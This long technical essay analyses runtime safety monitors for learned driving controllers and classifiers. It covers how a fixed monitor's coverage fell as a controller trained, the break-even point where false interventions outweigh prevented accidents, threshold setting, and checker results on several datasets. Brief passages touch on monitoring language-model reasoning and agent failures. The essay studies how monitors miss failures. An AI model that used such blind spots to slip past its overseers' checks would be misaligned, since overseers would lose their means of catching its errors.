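Chance is harder to rule out, because the paper gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of crashes behind each rate. If all 600 trips with doubled vehicles had ended in a crash, which is the maximum possible, the monitor would have missed about 150 crashes with C2 and 240 with C5. Each coverage figure would then have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and a drop from 75 to 60 percent would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

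The experiment gives strong evidence that coverage fell between these two versions, but weaker evidence that the car became less safe. On the same assumption, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 18 percent increase in crashes is from a decrease of about 4 percent to an increase of about 45 percent. Averaging the four levels gives an increase of 13 percent, with an interval from about 2 to 26 percent if we treat all the trips as independent. These intervals would be wider if there were fewer crashes.

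These intervals account only for random variation between trips. All five versions came from one training run, and a run with different random starting weights could have produced a controller with different faults. Terrosi and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot show whether such surprises are common or rare in real systems. They claim only that a safety argument may not assume the surprises are rare or impossible, and one example is enough to support that claim. To learn how often coverage falls, they propose repeating the training many times with more mature controllers.

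The controller was also far from roadworthy. Even with the monitor, C5 crashed about once every eight kilometres in default traffic. Terrosi and colleagues needed a controller that drove badly to collect enough crashes, and they warn against applying their numbers to real vehicles. A mature controller would produce different hazards. Further training could reduce coverage a lot by removing hazards that a simple brake can handle, but only if the controller still had many of them.

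The paper's explanation is that C2's faults, by chance, tended to cause accidents that the monitor could prevent. This fits the numbers, but the paper does not break the crashes down by type, so readers cannot tell which situations changed. If the rise in crashes was real, some hazards must also have become more frequent or harder to catch, as in the earlier three-version example. C5 may have driven faster, for instance, but the paper does not report each version's speed. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about which features of the training or the monitor caused the effect.

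All crashes counted equally, whether the car touched a fence at 10 km/h or hit a group of pedestrians at 50 km/h. Emergency braking that comes too late to prevent a crash can still make it much less severe, but the coverage figures don't include this benefit. Terrosi and colleagues leave severity to later studies.

Finally, the experiment did not test for net harm. The monitor could not cause accidents, because its brake worked only when a crash was two seconds away and the run ended as soon as the car avoided that crash. But with twice as many vehicles, the share of frames with a false alarm rose from 0.4 percent for C1 to 0.8 percent for C5. On a real road, any of those alarms could have triggered the brake.

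### The preliminary figures from 2021

In their February 2021 talk, Terrosi and colleagues presented earlier results for five controllers, also labelled C1 to C5, from 150 scenarios at four traffic levels. These results look quite different. Recall, which they defined the same way as coverage, was 0.75 for C1, rose to 0.82 for C2 and ended at 0.74 for C5. Precision, normally the share of alarms that are justified, fell from 0.63 to 0.10. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a combined score that is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for random guessing, fell from 0.68 to 0.28. They concluded that training brought the monitor closer to guessing.

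That conclusion is too strong because of how they calculated precision. They counted successes per crash, so a trip could contribute one at most. But they counted false alarms per frame, so a trip could contribute hundreds. Let R be recall, f the share of safe frames with a false alarm, and N the number of safe frames per crash. Then:

precision = R / (R + f × N)

A better controller drives for longer between crashes, which increases N, the number of safe frames per crash. Precision then falls even if the monitor performs as before. Between C3 and C5, recall went from 0.75 to 0.74 and the false alarm rate improved from 0.62 to 0.58 percent, but precision fell from 0.17 to 0.10. Solving the formula for N gives about 590 for C3 and about 1,150 for C5, so precision fell because the car drove nearly twice as long per crash.

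The Matthews coefficient uses the same mixed counts and has the same problem. A monitor that prevents three quarters of crashes and raises an alarm in fewer than 1 percent of safe frames performs far better than guessing. The low precision still matters in practice because passengers in a safer car would experience more false alarms for every crash prevented.

The talk and the paper also report different coverage. In 2021 the monitor prevented 74 percent of C5's crashes, compared with 54 to 60 percent in 2022, and neither source explains the difference. The controllers may have differed. By the formula above, the talk's C1 had only about 150 safe frames per crash, or 15 seconds of driving at ten frames a second. A car at 50 km/h covers little more than 200 metres in that time, whereas the paper's C1 drove about a kilometre per crash. In the 2021 data, coverage was almost the same at the end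 of training as at the start, so the evidence for a large fall comes only from the 2022 experiment.

### Related experiments since then

Nobody appears to have published a replication or extension of the experiment from 2023 to October 2026, whether by repeating the training to see how often coverage falls or by trying a better driver against the same kind of fixed brake. One could be among the few works that cite the paper by Terrosi and colleagues, for which the University of Florence's record lists six citations in Scopus and four in Web of Science.

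Training a network does not always make other kinds of monitor less effective. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) tested monitors that flag inputs unlike the training data. They repeated the test after each pass through the training data and found that detection improved as the network became better trained. Such monitors usually rely on the network's outputs or internal signals, so training the network changes the monitor's inputs. The lidar brake does not benefit from training in this way, and detecting an unfamiliar input is also a different task from preventing a crash.

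Language models are a looser comparison. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs that the answer will be unsafe. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, and finds that whether this training makes them easier to monitor depends strongly on the training data. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), extra training to make models easier to monitor helped three monitors predict unsafe answers on three benchmarks. Two of the monitors read the model's text, and the third used its internal signals. Terrosi and colleagues left open whether feeding the monitor's alerts into the controller's training would make the loss of coverage worse. These results suggest that the choice of training matters, but they measure how well monitors predict unsafe text, not how many accidents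 a brake prevents.

A robot experiment in *TAIL-Safe* (2026) shows how training can leave a monitor with almost nothing to detect. The monitor compared five copies of a controller, trained from different random seeds, and treated disagreement among them as a warning. On a candy-picking task, the monitor scored 0.525, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the controller failed in a familiar kind of situation, the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. The experiment did not test one controller at successive stages of training, so it does not show whether more training would have made the problem worse.

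Treating the controller and monitor as a single unit is one way to avoid relying on an old coverage figure. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses one failure rate for the pair in a mathematical model of autonomous vehicles. In its worst case, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ gave a probability above 3 percent of an accident within 9,100 hours of operation. The model uses the joint failure rate as an input, so a manufacturer would still have to measure it with the controller and monitor running together.

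## When false alarms cost more than the accidents prevented

Terrosi and colleagues left some harms out of their simulation, such as delays and accidents from needless braking. When these are counted, a monitor can do more harm than good. As training makes hazards rarer, the monitor has fewer accidents to prevent, but its false alarms do not fall in the same proportion, and every false intervention does some harm. If hazards keep getting rarer, the monitor must eventually cause more harm than it prevents.

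If a monitor's benefit shrinks towards zero but the harm from its false alarms does not, the harm will eventually exceed the benefit. People can still dispute each of these premises, and whether any real system is near that point.

### The break-even hazard rate

Suppose the controller produces h hazards per kilometre and the monitor has coverage c. Let L be the average loss from an accident, f the number of false interventions per kilometre, and K the average cost of one false intervention. K includes lost time, discomfort and any accidents that the needless braking causes, and it must be in the same unit as L, such as money. In each kilometre the monitor saves hcL on average and costs fK, so it helps as long as:

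h × c × L > f × K

It breaks even when the hazard rate is:

h = f × K / (c × L)

Below this rate, the system does better without the monitor.

In this invented example, the monitor has 80 percent coverage and intervenes falsely once per 10,000 km, and each false intervention does a thousandth as much harm as an accident. The monitor breaks even if hazards occur once per 8 million km. The table shows three controllers with this monitor, each driven for 100 million km.

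| Hazard rate | Hazards | Accidents prevented | False interventions | Their cost, in accidents | Net benefit, in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million km | 100 | 80 | 10,000 | 10 | +70 |
| 1 per 8 million km | 12.5 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 per 20 million km | 5 | 4 | 10,000 | 10 | −6 |

With the first controller, the monitor prevents eight times as much harm as it causes, but with the third, the safest of the three, it does net harm. The third car's losses are equivalent to 11 accidents with the monitor, one from a missed failure and ten from false interventions, but only 5 without it. A manufacturer that always tested with the monitor on would see losses fall from the equivalent of 30 accidents with the first controller to 11 with the third, and would see no sign that the monitor was now doing more harm than good.

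As coverage falls, the monitor breaks even at a higher hazard rate. If coverage halves from 80 to 40 percent, the break-even rate rises to one hazard per 4 million km. A controller with one hazard per 6 million km would then be better off without the monitor, although the monitor was worth having at 80 percent. The drop in coverage between C2 and C5 in the simulation's default traffic would raise the break-even hazard rate by a third if nothing else changed.

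### Why nearly all interventions can be false

In the first row of the table, the monitor prevents 80 accidents and stops the car needlessly 10,000 times. It is clearly worth having, even though fewer than 1 percent of its interventions are justified.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why rare events have this effect. Its first example is a medical test that gives the right answer for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people with a wrong result far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

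Axelsson then applies the calculation to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumes a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the software detects every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 98 percent are false. The detection rate has much less effect on the share of alarms that are genuine, which falls only from about 66 to 58 percent when detection drops from 100 to 70 percent at the lower false alarm rate.

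Axelsson concludes that false alarms are what limits such software, since a security officer who keeps finding nothing will stop looking. An automatic brake does not lose interest, so a low share of justified interventions is not in itself a reason to remove it. The break-even condition can also be written in terms of that share. The monitor helps if the share of its interventions that prevent an accident exceeds:

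K / (K + L)

If the cost of a false stop, K, is a thousandth of the cost of a crash, L, the minimum precision is about 0.1 percent, so the monitor can be worth having even when 999 of every 1,000 stops it triggers are false. Even if the drop in precision to 0.10 in Terrosi and colleagues' 2021 figures is taken at face value, it would count against their monitor only if a false stop cost at least a ninth as much as a crash.

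### Whether false alarms become rarer too

Whether a monitor is useful depends on the ratio of hazards to false interventions. If both fall by the same factor, a monitor that was worth having stays worth having. It becomes harmful on balance only if hazards fall faster than false interventions.

False alarms should remain about as frequent when the controller improves, because they happen during safe driving, and almost all driving is already safe. If a controller goes from one hazard per million km to one per 20 million, the amount of safe driving barely changes, so a lidar that sometimes detects exhaust fumes as an obstacle will keep doing so about as often.

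The simulation partly supports this. Between C2 and C5, crashes without the monitor fell by 42 percent in default traffic, while the share of safe frames with an alarm fell only from 0.7 to 0.6 percent. With twice as many vehicles, crashes fell by 26 percent and the alarm rate fell from 0.9 to 0.8 percent. The exact proportions are unreliable because Terrosi and colleagues rounded the alarm rates to one significant digit and reported them per frame rather than per kilometre. Over all of training, from C1 to C5, the alarm rate rose at every traffic level except the one with twice as many pedestrians, where it was unchanged.

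Some designers keep the false alarm rate constant on purpose. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for learned robot controllers that keeps adjusting its threshold to raise a false alarm on a fixed share of successful attempts. In simulation the rate stayed between 8.2 and 8.9 percent, but it rose to between 19 and 37 percent when several conditions changed at once. As the robot improves, such a monitor will raise slightly more false alarms, because more attempts succeed.

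A more skilful controller can also cause more false alarms. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on collision warnings, distinguishes two sources of unnecessary alerts. The sensor may report something that isn't there, or a real danger may go away before it matters. The second depends on what the driver does next. A cautious controller that merges only into large gaps rarely triggers the monitor. A better one may learn to merge safely into small gaps, but halfway through the merge the monitor detects a car closer than the stopping distance and brakes.

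Terrosi and colleagues' example of bold manoeuvres is a case of this. Such manoeuvres make false interventions more frequent and also more harmful, since stopping in the middle of a merge is more dangerous than stopping on an empty road. If both f and K doubled in the example above, the monitor would break even at one hazard per 2 million km instead of one per 8 million. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and a controller could equally learn to drive more smoothly and leave more room, which would reduce false alarms.

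### What a false intervention costs

The argument depends most on K. Suppose an accident costs a million euros on average and a needless stop costs one euro in lost time. With the same coverage and false intervention rate as before, the monitor would break even at one hazard per 8 billion km, a rate that hardly any manufacturer could demonstrate. If false interventions only caused delay, net harm would be little more than a theoretical possibility for cars.

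The table's figure of a thousandth of an accident per false stop would be right if one false stop in a thousand caused an accident as severe as those the monitor prevents. If the share were one in 100,000, the monitor would break even at one hazard per 800 million km. Whether a braking monitor on a good controller does net harm therefore depends mostly on how dangerous needless hard braking is, and less on lost time.

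Delay matters more when one false alarm ends the trip. Guerin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian crossing a car's path from between parked cars, and ran the scene 53 times with various faults in the camera images. Their monitor wrongly rejected only 6.5 percent of images, but any alarm stopped the car for good, so the car lost 80 percent of its driving time. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15 percent of runs, and the monitor prevented half of them.

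By the break-even formula, that monitor is worth having if hitting a pedestrian is worse than losing about 11 trips, which it is. But if accidents happened on one trip in a million instead of one in seven, the same monitor would lose 1.6 million trips' worth of driving for each accident it prevented. Guerin and colleagues filled their test with image faults, so the loss would be smaller in ordinary conditions.

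In Guerin and colleagues' other example, a false alarm can directly reduce safety. A drone that has lost its position looks for a place to land, and the monitor checks each candidate. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a good site can therefore leave the drone with a worse one. They note that Safety Gain, their measure of how much safer the monitor makes the system, is sometimes negative for this reason, though it was still positive on average across the test images.

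The clearest measured case of false alarms outweighing a monitor's benefits comes from robots. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates the false alarm rate above which a monitor does more harm than good, given how often the robot fails, how long its attempts last and when the alarms come. With one learned controller, the monitor detected 87.9 percent of failures, but its false alarm rate was 7.25 percent and the limit was 1.01 percent. With another, it detected 51.9 percent of failures, and its false alarm rate was 7.04 percent against a limit of 0.45 percent.

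Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would make the system worse if its false alarm rate exceeded about 3 percent with the first controller or 2 percent with the second. With a deliberately weakened controller, the limit rose to about 10 percent, presumably because there were more failures to catch.

These robots show that a monitor can do net harm, but they are a case where that happens easily. The calculation counts both a failure and a false alarm as a wasted attempt, so L is not much larger than K, and the monitor reaches its break-even point while failures are still common. In a car, an accident is far worse than an interrupted trip, so hazards have to become far rarer before a monitor reaches that point. The robots' developers had chosen the alarm rate without considering how much harm an intervention would do. *RESCUE* warns that such a target may be incompatible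 with the action that follows an alarm, and this warning applies to cars too.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Designers can change a threshold that has become too sensitive. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists later applied to human judgment, explains how to choose a new one. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with an eye-pressure test for glaucoma. In the paper's example, normal eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A pressure of 30 can come from either, so a doctor who has only this measurement must pick a cutoff and accept some errors.

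Lowering the cutoff finds more disease but produces more false alarms, and no cutoff avoids this tradeoff. In another of their illustrations, lowering the cutoff for breast cancer raises the share of cancers found from 80 to 95 percent and the share of healthy women wrongly flagged from 20 to 50 percent.

To decide between such options, Swets and colleagues use a formula that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. For a monitor, it can be simplified to:

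S = (probability of no hazard / probability of a hazard) × (K / L)

The monitor should intervene only when the evidence is at least S times as likely in a hazard as in safe driving. It needs stronger evidence when hazards are rarer or false alarms do more harm, and weaker evidence when accidents do more harm.

Suppose a monitor makes one decision every 100 metres and K is again a thousandth of L. The first controller has one hazard per million km, or one per 10 million decisions, so to justify an alarm the evidence must be 10,000 times as likely in a hazard as in safe driving. The third controller has one hazard per 20 million km, which raises the required ratio to 200,000. A threshold set correctly for the first controller is therefore 20 times too low for the third.

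A monitor that always had the best threshold could never do net harm, because one possible setting is to stay silent, which is the same as having no monitor. As hazards became rarer, such a monitor would intervene less, and its benefit would approach zero without becoming negative. A monitor therefore does net harm only when its threshold is wrong for the current controller, typically because somebody chose it for an earlier one.

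Finding the right threshold is difficult when hazards are rare. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out that placing a threshold using signal detection theory requires knowing the base rate, and nobody knows that rate well for a good controller. The engineer also needs to know how often each reading appears in hazards and in safe driving. Safe driving is plentiful, so its readings are easy to measure. But at one hazard per 20 million km, collecting 50 hazards would take a billion kilometres. Older versions of the controller produced more hazards, but as earlier sections showed, those may have been of a different kind.

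Learning the threshold from experience can go wrong too. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* updates its threshold only after attempts that succeed. When the experimenters had it update after every attempt, false alarms fell from 8.2 to 0.5 percent of successes, but the share of failures it flagged also fell, from 94.1 to 29.4 percent.

A higher threshold makes a braking monitor wait for better evidence, but at 50 km/h every tenth of a second of delay uses up 1.4 metres of stopping distance. Jones describes this as the fundamental trade-off of collision warnings, where earlier alerts give the driver more time to avoid the hazard but are more often unnecessary. For a very good controller, the best threshold may therefore be so high that the brake comes too late to prevent most accidents.

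The same reasoning applies to adding a second or third monitor, which makes the system more sensitive. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a network that finds the runway in camera images made an error on about 20 percent of them. The table shows the results, as shares of all images, as more monitors are added.

| Monitors | Errors correctly rejected | Good results wrongly rejected |
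|---|---|---|
| Network's internal signals | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| The same, plus aircraft position | 7.4% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus image appearance | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together reject 3.2 good results for each error they catch, so the set is worth having if an error does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected result. But the third monitor adds only 2.3 percentage points of caught errors for 10.8 points of wrong rejections, so it is worth adding only if an error does at least 4.7 times as much harm. If the true ratio were 4, an engineer who evaluated the set as a whole would keep the third monitor even though it did more harm than good.

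### Warnings and vetoes

So far the monitor has acted on every alarm. If it only warned, somebody else could decide what to do, and in theory that removes the risk of net harm. An ideal decision-maker who knows h, c, f, K and L would respond to warnings only if hcL exceeded fK, and otherwise ignore them. Per kilometre, the two arrangements are worth:

Fixed veto: hcL − fK

Warning to an ideal decision-maker: hcL − fK or zero, whichever is larger

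In the example, with one hazard per 20 million km, the veto does harm equivalent to 6 accidents per 100 million km, while the warning does none. The decision-maker could do even better by looking at the road and braking only when the warning seemed right.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) suggests a strict alarm threshold for automatic intervention, such as resetting an AI agent, and a more lenient one for alerting a human. The monitor it tested raises an alarm when an agent working on software problems keeps returning to the same states. The strict threshold caught only 11.3 percent of failures but raised no false alarms in the test. The lenient one caught 85.2 percent of failures, and 86.4 percent of its alarms were correct.

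Those shares depend on the mix of successes and failures in the test. If failures became a hundred times rarer relative to successes and nothing else changed, only about 6 percent of the lenient threshold's alarms would be correct. A threshold that produces no false alarms in a limited test may also still produce some over years of use.

Unlike ideal decision-makers, real operators may ignore an alarm system altogether if false alarms are frequent, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. A person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only if false alarms are relatively rare. Axelsson interprets studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships as suggesting that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. In the first row of the opening table, more than 99 percent of alarms are false. An automatic brake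 would still prevent 80 accidents in that case, but a person who received the same alarms as warnings would probably have stopped responding to them long before.

The monitor's veto is a crude rule, but it doesn't depend on the controller's judgment. A warning has a different weakness because the controller could overrule it whenever it judged the road to be clear. It would then do so in the hazards it had failed to recognise, which are the ones the monitor is there to catch.

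*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes acting on every alarm as costly when real intruders are rare, and the detector as useless if nobody acts on any. It proposes waiting-time policies as a middle option. A network administrator can often wait for more evidence, but the simulated car's monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash.

### The monitor as insurance against a bad update

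The calculation so far assumes that h is known. But h is unknown after each round of training, and the new controller may be worse than the old one, as C3 was in the simulation. A defender of the monitor can argue that it is there to protect against such updates, much as a household buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

The reply is stronger than it may seem. Take the controller with one hazard per 20 million km, for which the monitor does net harm. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the next update will instead cause one hazard per 10,000 km. The mean hazard rate is then:

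0.99 × (1 / 20,000,000) + 0.01 × (1 / 10,000) ≈ 1 / 950,000

This mean hazard rate is more than eight times the break-even rate, so the monitor is again worth having. The mean is the right rate to compare because the monitor's savings are proportional to the hazard rate. Nearly all of this mean comes from the unlikely bad case, and even a chance of about one in 1,300 of that case would be enough to justify the monitor. A manufacturer that measured an excellent hazard rate for the current version would still need to be very confident about the next version to justify removing the monitor.

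The calculation assumes that the bad controller stays on the road as long as a good one would, but a manufacturer would withdraw it once accidents mounted. With these figures, the monitor is worth having as insurance only if a bad version covers at least 7.5 percent of the distance that a version normally covers before its replacement. For a fleet that drives 100 million km with each version, that is 7.5 million km, in which about 750 accidents would occur without a monitor. Any competent manufacturer would withdraw the version much sooner. For a fleet that drives 100,000 km with each version, the threshold is 7,500 km, in which fewer than one accident would occur on average, so the manufacturer would probably have no warning in time.

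The insurance argument is therefore strong for small fleets with frequent updates and much weaker for a large fleet whose manufacturer watches every accident. A large fleet could still need the monitor if the new fault appeared only in rare conditions, such as the first snow of the winter, because thousands of cars might encounter those conditions on the same morning. The monitor also protects against failures that training does not affect, such as a broken camera or a crashed computer.

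The calculation assumed that the monitor would still prevent 80 percent of accidents after a bad update. If the update produced hazards that the monitor could not detect, the monitor would prevent none of the resulting accidents, and its false alarms would continue. The calculation should therefore use the mean of h × c (hazard rate times coverage), which can be much lower than the mean hazard rate multiplied by a coverage figure from an earlier version.

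A manufacturer that wanted to remove the monitor would also need a lot of evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that the hazard rate is below one per 8 million km, it would have to drive about 24 million km with one version of the controller and observe no hazards. Over that distance, the monitor would stop the car falsely about 2,400 times, and engineers would have to establish for each stop that no accident would have happened if the car had kept going.

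## How much service a checker gives up to avoid errors

False stops are hard to count on the road, but a monitor's false alarms are much easier to count when it checks a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "stop sign" or "network attack". The test data include the correct category for each input, so engineers can check whether each answer the monitor rejected was wrong.

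*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024) tested monitors of this kind, and a journal paper with the same title (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) added more designs. A fail-controlled classifier is a classifier together with its checker. For each input, the pair either delivers the classifier's answer or withholds it, which is called an omission. The checker turns some wrong answers into omissions, which the rest of the system can notice and react to. In most designs it does not correct any answers. Similarly, on an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers, a student who is unsure may do better to leave a question blank.

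### Counting errors and omissions

In one of the 2024 experiments, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had to distinguish attacks from normal network traffic. The table shows the result with one of the checkers, scaled to 1,000 predictions.

| | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer delivered | 733 | 22 | 755 |
| Answer withheld | 144 | 101 | 245 |
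| Total | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

Zoppi and colleagues describe such a table with these measures:

- Accuracy before checking, α = 877 / 1,000 = 87.7 percent
- Error before checking, ε = 123 / 1,000 = 12.3 percent
- Share of outputs rejected, φ = 245 / 1,000 = 24.5 percent
- Remaining error, εw = 22 / 1,000 = 2.2 percent
- Share of rejections that were real errors = 101 / 245 = 41 percent
- Share of errors removed = 101 / 123 = 82 percent

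Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) equate the last two measures with the checker's precision and coverage in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*. Coverage here is based on wrong answers, not accidents, and many wrong answers would never have caused an accident.

The remaining error is a share of all inputs, including those that got no answer. Of the 755 answers the system received, 2.9 percent were wrong.

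A checker that rejected 245 answers at random would have removed about 30 errors and 215 correct answers. Its coverage would equal the share of outputs it rejected, and its precision would equal the classifier's error rate. A coverage figure therefore means little without the rejection rate. The real checker did much better than chance, but it withheld 1.4 correct answers for every error it caught. By the earlier break-even rule, it is worth having only if an error does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a needless omission.

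### What each kind of check removed

The network data came from a public dataset called CICIDS18. Zoppi and colleagues used two others with tabular data: MetroPT, which covers air and oil leaks in metro equipment, and ARANCINO, which covers errors in software services. They removed some types of attack or failure from the training data but left them in the test data, to imitate unforeseen events. These unfamiliar cases made up 20 percent of the test data in CICIDS18, 12 percent in MetroPT and 8 percent in ARANCINO.

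The experiments used two basic checks. The input check in the table below is a decision tree that judges whether an input resembles the training data, without looking at the classifier's answer. The output check rejects an answer if the classifier assigns it too low a probability. The cutoff was set separately for each classifier to reject roughly 15 percent of answers. A combined checker rejects an answer if either check rejects it.

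These are the results for the random forest, as percentages of all inputs.

| Data and error before checking | Check | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18, 12.3% | Input | 10.0 | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| | Output | 8.4 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| | Both | 10.1 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| MetroPT, 12.6% | Input | 12.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Output | 1.1 | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| | Both | 12.5 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
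| ARANCINO, 6.3% | Input | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| | Output | 1.8 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| | Both | 4.7 | 11.7 | 1.6 |

No check was best on every dataset. On MetroPT, the input check removed nearly every error and rejected almost no correct answers, while the output check missed most errors because the forest assigned them high confidence. On CICIDS18, the output check removed two thirds of the errors and rejected very few correct answers. Adding the input check removed another 1.7 points of error but rejected a further 13.1 points of correct answers, about eight for each additional error removed.

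The MetroPT result may be too good to expect in practice. The forest's error rate was close to the share of unfamiliar data, which suggests that it failed almost only on the withheld type of leak. The input check was a decision tree, which learns from labelled examples of both classes, so it needed examples of "unfamiliar" data. If those resembled the withheld leaks, the check would do worse on a failure that nobody had thought of.

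Error checkers reduced service more for image classifiers. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, was wrong on 41 percent of the pictures in the STL-10 dataset. The strictest checker cut this to 14 percent, but it withheld the answer for more than half of the pictures, and nearly half of the withheld answers were correct. An output check alone roughly halved the errors and reduced correct answers from 59 to 51 percent of pictures.

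Khokhar and colleagues tested whether several checked classifiers together could avoid some of this loss. They compared three kinds of arrangement:

- Recovery blocks run the classifiers in sequence and deliver the first answer that passes its check.
- Voting runs them in parallel and delivers an answer only if enough of them agree.
- Stacking passes all their answers and confidence scores to a further classifier, which makes the final decision.

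On tabular data, voting left few errors but lost correct answers. Recovery blocks kept about as many correct answers as the plain random forest. One version ended with a decision tree that never withholds an answer, so it could not reject the hardest cases.

Stacking was the only arrangement that increased the number of correct answers, and on MetroPT it was nearly perfect. The final classifier had learned that when the other classifiers withheld an answer, the input was probably an anomaly, so it could answer "anomaly" instead of giving no answer. This works only when there are two possible answers, because a rejected picture of a flower, for example, could belong to any of the other species.

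Such groups also have the shared failures that Knight and Leveson found in separately written programs. Two of the candidates for the group were a plain decision tree and a logistic regression (a simpler statistical classifier) with an output check. Averaged over the three datasets, both were wrong on the same input about 6 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been less than 1 percent.

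SPROUT, a checker described in a 2026 paper by Khokhar and colleagues, combines nine measures of uncertainty and needs no access to the classifier's internal workings. One measure is whether other classifiers agree with the answer, and another is whether the classifier gives the same answer for similar training examples. The tests covered 35 datasets and more than 20 classifiers. In some cases SPROUT rejected every wrong answer, but judging that result also requires knowing how many correct answers it rejected.

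### The same checker on better and worse classifiers

Zoppi and colleagues applied the same checks to classifiers of different accuracy, so their results let us compare how a fixed checker performs when the classifier improves, although the experiments were not designed for this purpose. The table uses an input check based on linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical method. In each cell, the left figure is for logistic regression and the right figure is for the more accurate random forest.

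| Data | Error before checking | Coverage | Precision | Correct answers rejected, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | 24.5% → 12.3% | 22% → 72% | 23% → 38% | 17.8% → 14.4% |
| MetroPT | 15.0% → 12.6% | 83% → 98% | 68% → 67% | 5.8% → 6.0% |
| ARANCINO | 13.9% → 6.3% | 26% → 28% | 60% → 30% | 2.4% → 4.3% |

The check looks only at inputs, so it rejects the same share of them whichever classifier it protects, which is 6.1 percent on ARANCINO. The random forest would have answered more of those rejected inputs correctly, so the number of correct answers lost rose by more than three quarters and the check's precision halved. False alarms therefore became more frequent with the better classifier, whereas in the previous section their frequency stayed about the same when the controller improved.

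Unlike in the driving simulation, coverage rose with the better classifier on all three datasets, most of all on CICIDS18. Per 1,000 inputs in that dataset, the forest made 89 errors on inputs the check rejected and 35 on the rest, while logistic regression made 54 and about 190. The forest therefore made fewer errors overall but more on the rejected inputs. In Popov and Strigini's terms, its failures overlapped with the monitor's strengths. This is probably because the forest failed mainly on attacks it had never seen, while logistic regression also made many mistakes on ordinary traffic, which an input check is not designed to reject. Khokhar and colleagues' results with another input check show the same pattern. On ARANCINO, coverage was 26 percent for a classifier with a 16.7 percent error rate and 70 percent for a forest with a 6.2 percent error rate.

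An output check can have the opposite effect because it relies on the classifier's own confidence. Zoppi and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that rejected any answer with a probability below 80 percent. On CICIDS18, this rule cut logistic regression's errors from 24.5 to 1.7 percent. The forest had half as many errors to begin with, but the rule left them at 12.3 percent because the forest's confidence was nearly always high. The forest therefore ended up with seven times as many errors as logistic regression.

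The less accurate pair, which used logistic regression, withheld 62 percent of its answers to avoid errors. But even among the answers it delivered, only 4.5 percent were wrong, compared with 12.3 percent for the pair that used the forest. Here the better classifier clearly made the checked system less reliable, though this happened on only one of the three datasets and the rule was poorly suited to the forest.

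Setting the cutoff separately for each classifier helps but doesn't make coverage predictable. XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, had almost the same error rate on CICIDS18 as the forest. With a cutoff set for XGBoost, the output check caught 38 percent of its errors, compared with 68 percent of the forest's.

All of these comparisons are between different types of classifier, so they cannot show how coverage would change as one network continued training.

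### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many monitors for machine-learned perception are out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2025 review by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, argues that unfamiliar inputs are often the wrong thing to detect. A network may recognise a pedestrian correctly in snow even if its training data contained none, and it may miss one on an ordinary sunny day. A detector working as designed would flag the snowy image, which is a false alarm, and accept the sunny one, which is a missed failure.

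The usual tests hide this problem. Researchers often train a network on one set of images, then test how well the detector tells those images apart from images in another set. They could instead use the same images to test whether the detector flags the network's wrong answers. According to the review, an earlier benchmark by Ferreira and others found that most detectors of unfamiliar inputs had many false alarms and many misses. Several methods performed poorly in that benchmark despite good results in their original papers.

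In image tests, Zoppi and colleagues rotated, recoloured or added noise to 30 percent of the pictures. On a dataset of fruit, a checker that combined input and output checks removed 86 percent of the network's errors, but three out of four answers it rejected were correct. They observe that input checks reject correct answers when the classifier is robust enough to handle the unfamiliar pictures.

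A common score for detectors is the share of bad inputs they catch when the threshold is set to accept 95 percent of good ones. At that threshold, a detector checking ten good images a second from a camera would wrongly reject one every two seconds on average. Another common score, the area under the ROC curve, summarises performance over all thresholds, so it does not show how many correct answers would be lost at the chosen threshold.

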